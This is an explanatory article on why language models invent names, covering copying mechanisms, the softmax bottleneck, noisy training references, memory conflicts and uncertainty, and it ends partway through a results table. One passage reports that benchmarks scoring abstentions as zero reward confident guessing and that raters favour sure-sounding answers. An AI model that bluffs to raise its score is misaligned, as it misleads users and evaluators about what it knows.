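# Invented names in generated text: do copy-aware output layers reduce them?

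## What is an invented name, and how does a model pick its next word?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To write, it adds a word, predicts again, and repeats this until the text is complete. The result is usually fluent, but it sometimes contains a name, an object or a fact that nothing in the preceding text supports, which researchers call a hallucination. One explanation for invented names is that the model failed to copy a word already in the text, and several research groups have redesigned the last step of the model to make copying easier.

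*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The prompt lists plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons in front of the speaker, and ends with "I pick up the". GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, may continue with "phone", which is not on the list. In a version of GPT-2 with a nearly standard last step, "keys" was the most probable next word at 10.8%. "Phone" had 2.0%, more than any of the other four listed objects. "Balloons" had 1.9%, and plates, scissors and toys did not reach the top five. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, was already unlikely to make this mistake.

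The error does more damage when the name is a person's. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared machine summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system called him "Zac Goldwin". Another called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". A third replaced him with Sadiq Khan, the Labour politician whom the BBC expected to be his main rival. The article mentions UKIP supporters, and UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so "Nigel" probably came from his name. The system that produced "Nigel Goldsmith" already had a pointer network, an added component that can copy words straight from the source, so the ability to copy did not prevent the error in this case.

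### From the context to the next word

Models work with tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but a rarer surname may take several, which the model has to reproduce one at a time. "Goldwin" looks like a name the model copied correctly through "Gold" and then got wrong at the next token, though that is a guess from the spelling.

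When a model predicts the next token, its context is the prompt or source document plus everything the model has written so far. An invented name becomes part of the context as soon as the model writes it, so the model can copy it later.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes the context through a stack of layers. The stack outputs a hidden state, a vector (a list of numbers) that summarises the context to predict the next token. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 numbers. The output layer, or LM head, then turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. For each token, the output layer holds a token embedding, a vector as long as the hidden state. Training sets these embeddings, which then stay the same in every context.

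To score a token, the layer multiplies the hidden state and the token's embedding entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities. With h for the hidden state and w_v for the embedding of token v:

logit(v) = h · w_v

p(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ_u exp(logit(u))

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and one token's probability can rise only if others fall. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The table below uses their logits and probabilities. The two-number embeddings and the hidden state of (1, 2) are made up to produce those logits.

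| Token | Embedding | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4×1 + 0.4×2 = 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5×1 + 0.2×2 = 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.3×1 + 0.2×2 = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.1×1 − 0.3×2 = −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

A decoding method then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, which is why large models usually use some form of sampling. But plain random sampling picks an odd word fairly often, because the tail of the distribution contains so many of them, even though each one is improbable.

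The decoding method affects how often the model wrongly writes "phone". Under greedy decoding it writes "keys" every time, so the error never appears. Under plain sampling "phone" appears about once in fifty runs. A common compromise is to sample only from the k most probable tokens. With k set to five, the share of "phone" rises to about one in eleven, because the five most probable words held only 23% of the total probability. Another compromise, temperature sampling, divides every logit by a fixed number before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so "keys" goes from about five times as likely as "phone" to about 29 times. The output layer is identical in all these cases, so comparing how often two models invent things means little unless both use the same decoding method. Greedy decoding still produces an error when the wrong name is the most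 probable token.

### Faithful, factual, or neither

In completion, the model continues a text that someone has begun, and very little limits what may come next. A story can introduce a new character at any point, and Maynez and colleagues even write that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". The phone is odd after such a list, and most readers would take it for a mistake, but the speaker might have one in a pocket, so it doesn't contradict the text.

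Summarisation is stricter because each statement in a summary either follows from the source text or does not. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world. A statement can easily have one without the other. The BBC article on Goldsmith doesn't give the year of the election, but one machine summary correctly put it in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, so that detail is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats an error in its source.

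Definitions of "hallucination" differ in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin use the word for text that is factually incorrect, above all for invented people and facts, so by their definition "2016" is not a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues count any span that the input document does not support, even if it is true. It is sensible to judge by the source text when there is one, and by the facts when there isn't. The source can support a detail without stating it, however. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives an example in which a summary correctly mentions three fugitives although the word "three" never appears in the source. A reader can infer the number, so it is not a hallucination.

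Maynez and colleagues also divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination uses terms from the source but misrepresents the source's information about them, as when Sadiq Khan becomes a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain, such as "Nigel". They class "Zac Goldwin" as extrinsic because the name is not in the article, even though it contradicts the correct name, Goldsmith, which is. Their usage is clearer than the common shorthand that intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic ones add to it, which works most of the time but not for invented names like this one.

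Annotators read four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. These rates are high partly because the dataset's human-written summaries often add facts themselves.

### Four ways to get a name wrong

Here is a short version of the Goldsmith story: "Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. His main rival is likely to be Sadiq Khan. The current mayor will step down next year." A summary of it can make an error involving a name, or at least go beyond the source, in four ways. The spokesman in the third row is fictitious.

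| Case | Summary | Is the written name in the source? | Is the right name in the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name was there, and the model did not copy it | Zac Goldwin has won the Conservative nomination. | No | Yes |
| Another name from the source took its place | Sadiq Khan has won the Conservative nomination. | Yes | Yes |
| The name came from nowhere | Goldsmith has won, said party spokesman Martin Hale. | No | There is no right name |
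| The name is true but absent from the source | Goldsmith hopes to succeed Boris Johnson. | No | No, but the written name is correct |

Only "Goldwin" is clearly a copying error. The correct word was in the context, and an output layer that gave it more probability would have made the error less likely.

The model did copy Sadiq Khan's name from the context, but from the wrong place. Goldsmith's name is also in the context, so a layer that favours all context words favours both names. The error was linking the wrong person to the event.

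The spokesman's name is a different problem because the source doesn't contain one to copy. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* tests a method that replaces extrinsic names in a finished summary with names from the source. The method fails when the source has no correct replacement, and a wrong swap turns an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one. A layer that relies too heavily on the source could make a similar error by producing "Sadiq Khan" instead of "Martin Hale", so that the summary wrongly says Khan announced his rival's victory.

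Boris Johnson was the mayor, and whether such an addition is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that such additions can help the reader. In their example, the source has only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Strictly, an invented name is one that neither the context nor the facts support, which includes Goldwin and the spokesman but not Khan or Johnson.

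Cao and colleagues also labelled all 2,838 entities in 800 summaries generated by BART, a pretrained summarisation model. Entities include dates and numbers as well as names.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the source but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the source and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| From the source but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

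Cao and colleagues found that about half of the entities BART added were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues, using the same collection of BBC articles, found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Much of the gap probably comes from how they counted. Cao and colleagues judged one entity at a time. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries and counted one as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so a single false detail made a summary erroneous no matter how many true ones it added. The two studies also tested different models.

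In this sample, failed copying can account for at most the 421 false or unverifiable entities, which are 46% of the 917 that the source did not support. It probably accounts for a good deal less, because the 421 include both the Goldwin type and the spokesman type, which Cao and colleagues did not separate. The sample covers only one model on one dataset, but this limit is relevant to claims that a new output layer reduces hallucination in general.

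### How a transformer copies without a special part

Copying is a large part of a language model's task. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appeared earlier in their context. Transformers learn to exploit this repetition through attention, which lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Each layer has several units, called attention heads, that do this in parallel.

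The best-known copying circuit is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as a rule that predicts B after the sequence A B … A. Suppose the context contains "Zac Goldsmith" and the model has just written "Zac" again. A head in an earlier layer has already stored at each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Goldsmith" holds a record of "Zac". In a later layer, the induction head matches the current "Zac" to that record, attends to the position of "Goldsmith" and raises that token's logit. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it can copy a name that did not appear in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during standard training.

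*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later described a second route for copying, in which heads copy a whole multi-token word or name as a unit of meaning rather than one token at a time. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-by-token heads in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and had it copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Paraphrasing is harmless for most words, but names can't be paraphrased.

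This machinery made a separate copying component look redundant. Chang and colleagues give this as a major reason why pointer networks, which were popular in the models before transformers, became rare in the pretrained models that followed. Godey and Artzi also date the networks' decline to the arrival of attention-based models. Both groups think the field dropped pointer networks too soon. An induction head can find "Goldsmith", but that information still has to pass through a single hidden state and the output layer. Such a layer can express only some probability distributions. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, may keep the right word from getting the probability it should have.

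## Where do invented names come from?

The softmax bottleneck can explain an invented name only if a better output layer would have led the model to write the right one, and often it would not have. The model may have learned from its training examples to add names that are not in the source text, or it may use a fact memorized in training instead of the one in the text. Sometimes there is no right name to copy. Researchers have tested several of these causes without changing the output layer.

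### Training summaries with names the article lacks

Summarisation models usually learn from pairs of an article and a human-written summary, called the reference. Training raises the probability of every token in the reference, whether or not the article supports it. If the references often contain names that are not in the articles, the model learns to add such names.

XSum, the collection of 226,711 BBC articles that includes the Goldsmith story, has this fault because each reference is the article's own opening sentence and the source text is the rest of the article. A journalist who gives a full name and job title in the first sentence may not repeat them. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the references for their 500 articles, and 76.9% contained unsupported content, about the same as the 73% to 79% for machine summaries.

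Although the totals are similar, only 7.4% of the references contained an intrinsic hallucination, against 17% to 20% of the machine summaries, so the models can't have learned all of those errors from the references. The journalists' additions were also presumably true (Maynez and colleagues assumed this and did not check), while most of the models' additions were false. The models seem to have learned to add background without learning the facts the journalists drew on.

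The best evidence for this cause is an experiment that changed only the data. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used software to find the names in each reference and checked whether they appeared in the article. In XSum's training set, 79.0% of the names did, compared with 96.5% in CNN/DailyMail, another news collection. They then dropped every XSum pair whose reference contained a name missing from its article, about a third of the 203,540 pairs, and trained BART on the rest.

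After the filtering, entity precision, the share of names in a summary that also appear in the source, rose from 93.6% to 98.2% with the same output layer. Before it, BART wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands drink less coffee "than those in the UK", although the article never mentions the UK. Afterwards, its summary of that article named no country. Overall, the model still produced 79.6% of the names in the references, compared with 80.3% before, which suggests that it had not simply learned to avoid names.

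The measure is lenient, since "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the summary, and it ignores dates and numbers. Nan and colleagues also tested on articles that had passed the same filter, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be on all of XSum. With a stricter count, Cao and colleagues put about 150,000 XSum training pairs in the noisy group and 50,000 in the clean one. When they trained models on mixtures of the two groups, noisier mixtures led to fewer factual entities. With the size of the training set held fixed, noisier mixtures also seemed to raise ROUGE, the standard score for word overlap with the reference, so a team that selects its model by ROUGE may choose one that invents more names.

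Easier copying doesn't remove this cause, because a copy-aware output layer learns from the same references when to copy, and about a fifth of the names in XSum's references don't appear in the source. The pointer network that Maynez and colleagues tested still hallucinated in about three quarters of its summaries. Copying may help slightly. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) reports better consistency on four datasets from a mechanism that copies whole names. But on Nan and colleagues' filtered data, a better layer could correct at most 1.8% of names.

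### When memory overrides the text

A model also stores facts in its weights during training, and these can conflict with the text it is given. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested which one a model follows by planting false names in passages, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model answered "Germany".

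That answer is true, so by the strict definition "Germany" is unfaithful but not invented. The false passage only serves to show where the answer came from. Relying on memory does harm when the passage is right and the memory is out of date. For example, a model trained while Boris Johnson was mayor of London might name Johnson in a summary of a much later article about the mayor.

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, then sorted its answers to the altered version into original, substitute and other. Their memorisation ratio is

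original / (original + substitute)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the other answers, which were common. In a sample of 40 of them, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, given a passage that gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird", although the name means "the crazy chicken". The model also shortened some planted names, such as "New Amsterdam" to "Amsterdam", which looks more like a copying error than a remembered answer.

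The models were from T5, Google's family of text-generating transformers. On questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter model to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter one. Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, with the planted name as the correct answer. The table shows the ratio before and after, along with accuracy on unaltered passages.

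| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New question, answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New question, answer not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

Again, changing the data nearly removed the error, and accuracy fell only on questions the model had already seen. The third row shows that when the answer was new to the model's question-answering training, the model hardly ever answered from memory, even before the fix.

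The follow-up *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It gave a model several passages per question and altered some or all of them, again using answers that weren't in the training set. When every passage was altered, the model gave the planted answer 68% of the time and never gave the original. When half were altered, it gave the original 45.5% of the time and the planted answer 27.5%. Memory may have favored the original when the passages disagreed, though the altered passages may also have read less naturally. These models are small and old by current standards. The trend with model size that Longpre and colleagues found suggests that larger models would rely on memory more, but training on altered passages worked so well that the trend can't simply be extended to today's models.

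Of these causes, easier copying has the best chance of helping with memory conflict. The right name is in the context but the model produces one from outside it, so a layer that raises the scores of context words could correct the error. Longpre and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the model could answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage. The memorisation ratio fell to almost nothing, but the model didn't always select the right stretch. For at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it now gave neither the original nor the planted answer, and on news questions this rose to 27%. In most of the sampled cases, it had selected an unrelated stretch of the passage.

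### Uncertainty at the start of an invention

A model may also have no strong preference for any next token. Conditional entropy measures this. It is "conditional" because the probabilities depend on the source text and on the summary so far:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every token v

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Suppose a model has written "The Conservative candidate is Zac" in a summary, and each surname is one token. If the model gives "Goldsmith" a probability of 0.97 and three other names 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 with natural logarithms. If it gives all four names a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39.

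van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured the entropy of two summarisation models on the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. At the first token of an unsupported span, the average was 4.20 in one model and 3.11 in the other. At supported tokens it was 3.81 and 2.39. (The paper's text and its table disagree on which model is which, but the gap has the same direction in both.) At later tokens within an unsupported span, entropy fell back to 3.74 and 2.45, close to the level for supported text. This makes sense for names. Once "Nigel" is on the page, the model has a context in which "Nigel" belongs, and it continues from there with ordinary confidence.

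However, journalists, not the models, wrote the unsupported words in this test. The result shows that a model is uncertain where a human writer adds something the article lacks. This is expected, because the article gives the model no way to predict the addition. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when a model starts inventing something itself.

Van der Poel and colleagues suppose that an uncertain model falls back on words that were frequent in training. They did not test this directly, but they built a decoding method on it. When entropy passes a threshold, the method scores each token as

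log p(v | source, summary so far) − λ × log p(v | summary so far)

The second term comes from a separate language model that is not given the source, so it penalises words that would be likely in any summary. In terms of probabilities, when λ = 0.5, the method divides a word's probability with the source by the square root of its probability without it. Suppose "London" has a probability of 0.20 with the source and 0.25 without it, while "Powys" has 0.10 with the source and 0.0001 without it. "London" then scores 0.4 and "Powys" scores 10, so "Powys" ranks higher even though "London" is more likely given the source.

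The gains were small and appeared on only one of the two measures. FACTScore, which here relies on a classifier trained for XSum, rose from 0.155 to 0.167 in one model and from 0.126 to 0.128 in the other. FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary is consistent with its source, fell from 0.221 to 0.193 in the first model and from 0.232 to 0.227 in the second. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because FactCC was trained on a different news collection, but they had no human judgments to check which measure was right.

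One of the paper's examples shows a risk of the method. An article reports that a drunk driver killed a police community support officer on a motorbike. The ordinary summary mentions "the death of a man", but in the summary produced with the new decoding, the driver had "killed a couple". The model may have taken the words "a couple" from the article, where the driver admits having drunk "a couple of pints".

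Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, narrow the hypothesis to words typical of the article's topic. Their method penalises those words instead, and they report better faithfulness on XSum. This improvement fits the fallback account but doesn't prove it, since any method that favours words tied to the source might have the same effect.

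Whether easier copying would help depends on why the entropy is high. In the GPT-2 example, the five most probable words after "I pick up the" held only 23% of the probability, which puts the entropy above 3. Splitting all the probability equally among the five listed objects would have given an entropy of 1.61. GPT-2 may not have represented that the next word should come from the list, or it may have done so but had an output layer that could not express it. The entropy would look the same in both cases, but a new output layer could fix only the second. For a name missing from the article, like the spokesman's, such a layer would lower the entropy and still produce a wrong name.

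### Guessing when there is nothing to copy

Many questions come with no source text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a simpler task, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

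generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Standard pretraining also keeps δ small. If nothing distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the sorting error approaches one half, and the bound on the generation error approaches one.

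For arbitrary facts like these, the proof implies, as a rule of thumb, that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further birthday statements would then concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. For those people, the model has learned that a date comes next but not which date, so it produces a plausible one. The same should hold for a spokesman's name.

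The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to decline, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only raise the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when t is 0.9. A guess that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

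Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound sure. Some researchers hold that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues disagree about what this means in practice, since a system that answers a fixed set of questions and declines the rest would never hallucinate. Such a system would be far less useful, but the example shows that a model without an answer doesn't have to invent one.

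Models seem to carry a signal for whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler components. One component was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as the basketball player LeBron James. Another was active for unfamiliar names, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and the song title "Turquoise Submarine".

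Artificially strengthening these components changed how the 2-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" component strengthened, it declined almost every question. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" component also reduced attention to the name from later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about it. So at least some inventions may begin when a model treats an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

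AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess by asking factual questions and letting them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals therefore has a rate of 50%. In a listing by Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and either declined the rest or got them wrong.

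A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest in the same listing, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. The benchmark's main score avoids this problem by adding points for right answers and subtracting them for wrong ones, so a model with equal numbers of each scores zero. When the benchmark appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because it was more accurate. In the later listing that includes MiniCPM5-1B, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 44 out of a possible 100.

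Easier copying can't help with any of these questions, because the context does not contain the answer. It could help only if the system first looked up a relevant page and added it to the context.

However, Kalai and colleagues' theory also allows for errors caused by the output layer. Besides missing knowledge, they list "poor models" as a cause, meaning models whose design cannot represent the right pattern. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", so it makes the same prediction after both and gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. If a transformer finds the right name but its output layer cannot give that name enough probability, the resulting error belongs in the same category.

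## Why can the output layer fail to copy a word from the context?

The smallest GPT-2 computes about 50,000 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers, so most combinations of logits are impossible. The model may therefore be unable to give several context words a high probability without also raising the probability of a word that is not in the context.

### The rank argument

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described this limit with a table that has a row for every context and a column for every token. Each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. A perfect model would reproduce the table exactly, but the entries in a real model's table always have the form

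log p(v | c) = h_c · w_v − log Z_c

where h_c is the hidden state for context c, w_v is the embedding of token v, and Z_c is the softmax denominator, which is the same across a row.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. If the hidden state has d numbers, every row of dot products can be built this way from the same d rows, one for each number in an embedding. Subtracting log Z_c adds one more row to these, all ones. The model's table therefore has a rank of at most d + 1, or 769 for the smallest GPT-2. If the true table has a higher rank, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however large the rest of the network is and however long it trains.

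The rank of the true table is unknown because nobody has the true probabilities, but Yang and colleagues argue that it is plausibly high. "North" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but seldom in a textbook on US domestic history, and language is full of such dependencies on context. If a few hundred rows could be combined to produce all the others, a few hundred basic meanings would generate all other meanings, and linguists know of no such set.

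A longer hidden state would raise the limit, but every token would then need a longer embedding. Yang and colleagues instead proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which derives several hidden states from the original one, computes a full probability distribution from each and takes a weighted average:

p(v | c) = Σ_k π_k × softmax(h_k · w)_v

The weights π_k add up to one and depend on the context. The averaging has to come after the softmax, because an average of hidden states is just another hidden state with the same limit on rank, whereas the logarithm of an average of probabilities can have any rank. On the standard Penn Treebank test collection, the mixture lowered a recurrent model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts real text) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

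The rank argument doesn't show which contexts or tokens have errors. All the errors could fall on words so improbable that no reader would see them. Rank is also a poor guide to how much a new output layer will help. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, cite *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, an empirical study of rank and performance, as evidence that the theory can't fully explain why mixtures work.

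### King, woman, man and queen

Chang and McCallum looked for cases in which the error affects the most probable words. In their main example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and the text ends with "the jester decided on the". The next word should be "king" or "woman", with similar probabilities. GPT-2 may rank "queen" second, although no queen appears in the text.

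The cause is the arrangement of the embeddings. A context that favours "queen" over "king" usually favours "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so training makes the step from "king" to "queen" about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The four words then form a parallelogram. In a simplified version with two-number embeddings,

man = (0, 0), woman = (1, 0), king = (0, 1), queen = (1, 1)

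A hidden state (a, b) gives "man" a logit of 0, "woman" a, "king" b and "queen" a + b. The logits of "king" and "woman" add up to a + b, and so do those of "man" and "queen". Adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so for every possible hidden state

P(king) × P(woman) = P(man) × P(queen)

Now suppose "king" and "woman" each have probability p. The probabilities of "man" and "queen" then multiply to p², so their sum is at least 2p. All four probabilities add up to at least 4p, and since this total can't exceed 1, p is at most 1/4. Even at this limit, a model that samples its next word will write "man" or "queen" half the time.

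The constraint also limits unequal probabilities. If "king" has 70%, "woman" can have at most 2.7%. "King" and "woman" can't both outrank "man" and "queen", because their logits would then have a larger sum than the other pair's, and the two sums must be equal. Words at adjacent corners can still both be likely, as when the hidden state (0, 10) gives "king" and "queen" almost half the probability each.

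Unlike the rank limit, this limit may remain even with a longer hidden state. If king + woman = man + queen holds exactly, the limit applies whether the embeddings have two numbers or 12,288, as in GPT-3. Chang and McCallum prove a general version for any set of words whose embeddings are linearly dependent, meaning some weighted sum of them is zero. Under a mild condition on where the embeddings lie, some group of words in the set can't all have positive logits higher than the rest.

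### Adding a second hidden state

Chang and colleagues remove the limit by scoring words in the context with one hidden state and all other words with another. The jester's sentence contains "king" and "woman" but not "man" or "queen". The table below compares four scoring methods, using the simplified embeddings and a vocabulary of only these four words.

| Hidden states | man | woman | king | queen |
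|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) for every word | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| (5, 5) for every word | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| (5, 5) for context words, (0, 0) for the others | 0.3% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.3% |
| Equal mixture of softmaxes from (5, −5) and (−5, 5) | 0.7% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 0.7% |

A single hidden state that gives high scores to both "king" and "woman" also gives a high score to "queen", which lies further in the same direction. With a second hidden state for the context words, the model can raise their scores without raising that of "queen". A mixture of softmaxes also works, by pointing one hidden state at each word, but it has to score the whole vocabulary twice. In Chang and McCallum's tests on the smallest GPT-2, a mixture of three softmaxes took 130 milliseconds per batch, compared with 84 for one softmax.

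The separate hidden state helps only if the interfering words are absent from the context. If the jester had to choose between the king and the woman in a passage that also mentioned the queen and the man, all four words would share a hidden state again and the limit of 1/4 would return. An article that names many politicians could cause the same problem, though the wrong name would at least come from the article.

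The second hidden state can also lower the probability of context words, which is useful when the text should not repeat them. Suppose a list of racket sports begins with "tennis", and "badminton" and "squash" are equally good continuations. If the embedding of "tennis" lies midway between theirs, a single hidden state always gives "tennis" the average of their logits, so when those two are equally likely, "tennis" is as likely as either. A model with only these three words would repeat "tennis" a third of the time, and a layer that raised the probability of every context word would make it do so more often. With a hidden state of its own, "tennis" can have a very low logit while the other two stay high. Chang and colleagues report that their layers learn to copy context words in some places and exclude them in others.

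### When the parallelogram is only approximate

Real embeddings don't fit the pattern exactly. If king + woman = man + queen + ε, where ε is a small leftover vector, the equation becomes

P(king) × P(woman) = exp(h · ε) × P(man) × P(queen)

and the highest probability that "king" and "woman" can both have rises from 1/4 to

1 / (2 × (1 + exp(−h · ε / 2)))

Chang and McCallum give an example in which ε has a length of at most 0.01 and the hidden state a length of at most 20. The product h · ε is then at most 0.2, and the limit is 26%, hardly better than before. For the two words to reach 45% each, h · ε would have to be 4.4, which needs an ε at least 22 times as long. In the approximate case, a hidden state that separates the pairs may therefore exist, but it has to extend far in the direction of ε, which also changes the scores of unrelated words. Training may not find such a state.

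Chang and McCallum tested how close real embeddings come to exact dependence by comparing sets of related words with random sets in several models. Sets of analogous words, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and sets of similar words were both closer to dependence than random sets. Larger models were not consistently further from it. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was further from dependence than the smallest GPT-2 on analogous words but closer on similar words. The 11-billion-parameter T5 was closer to dependence than the smallest T5. These measures are relative and don't show what probabilities each model can reach.

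### Evidence from GPT-2

To test whether GPT-2 has this problem, Chang and McCallum built a dataset of ambiguous sentences. They took word pairs from a standard collection of analogies: two sets of countries and their capitals, US cities and their states, and family words such as "king" and "queen". They inserted two of the four words from an analogy into a template. In one example, the speaker has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of them more, and the sentence stops at "which is". Either "Paris" or "Germany" is a correct next word, and the data contains both answers equally often.

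Some sentences use words from opposite corners of the parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", and others use adjacent ones, such as "king" and "queen". If the geometry is the cause, a single hidden state should do worse on sentences that use opposite corners. The researchers trained the models on 122,000 sentences and froze the output embeddings so that the models couldn't solve the task by moving the words. They tested on another 122,000 sentences, whose word pairs did not appear in training. The table shows the perplexity of one softmax, then of a mixture of three.

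| Relation | Opposite corners | Adjacent corners |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.30 → 2.18 | 2.42 → 2.26 |
| Capitals of the world | 2.00 → 1.60 | 1.91 → 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 → 1.85 | 2.26 → 2.04 |
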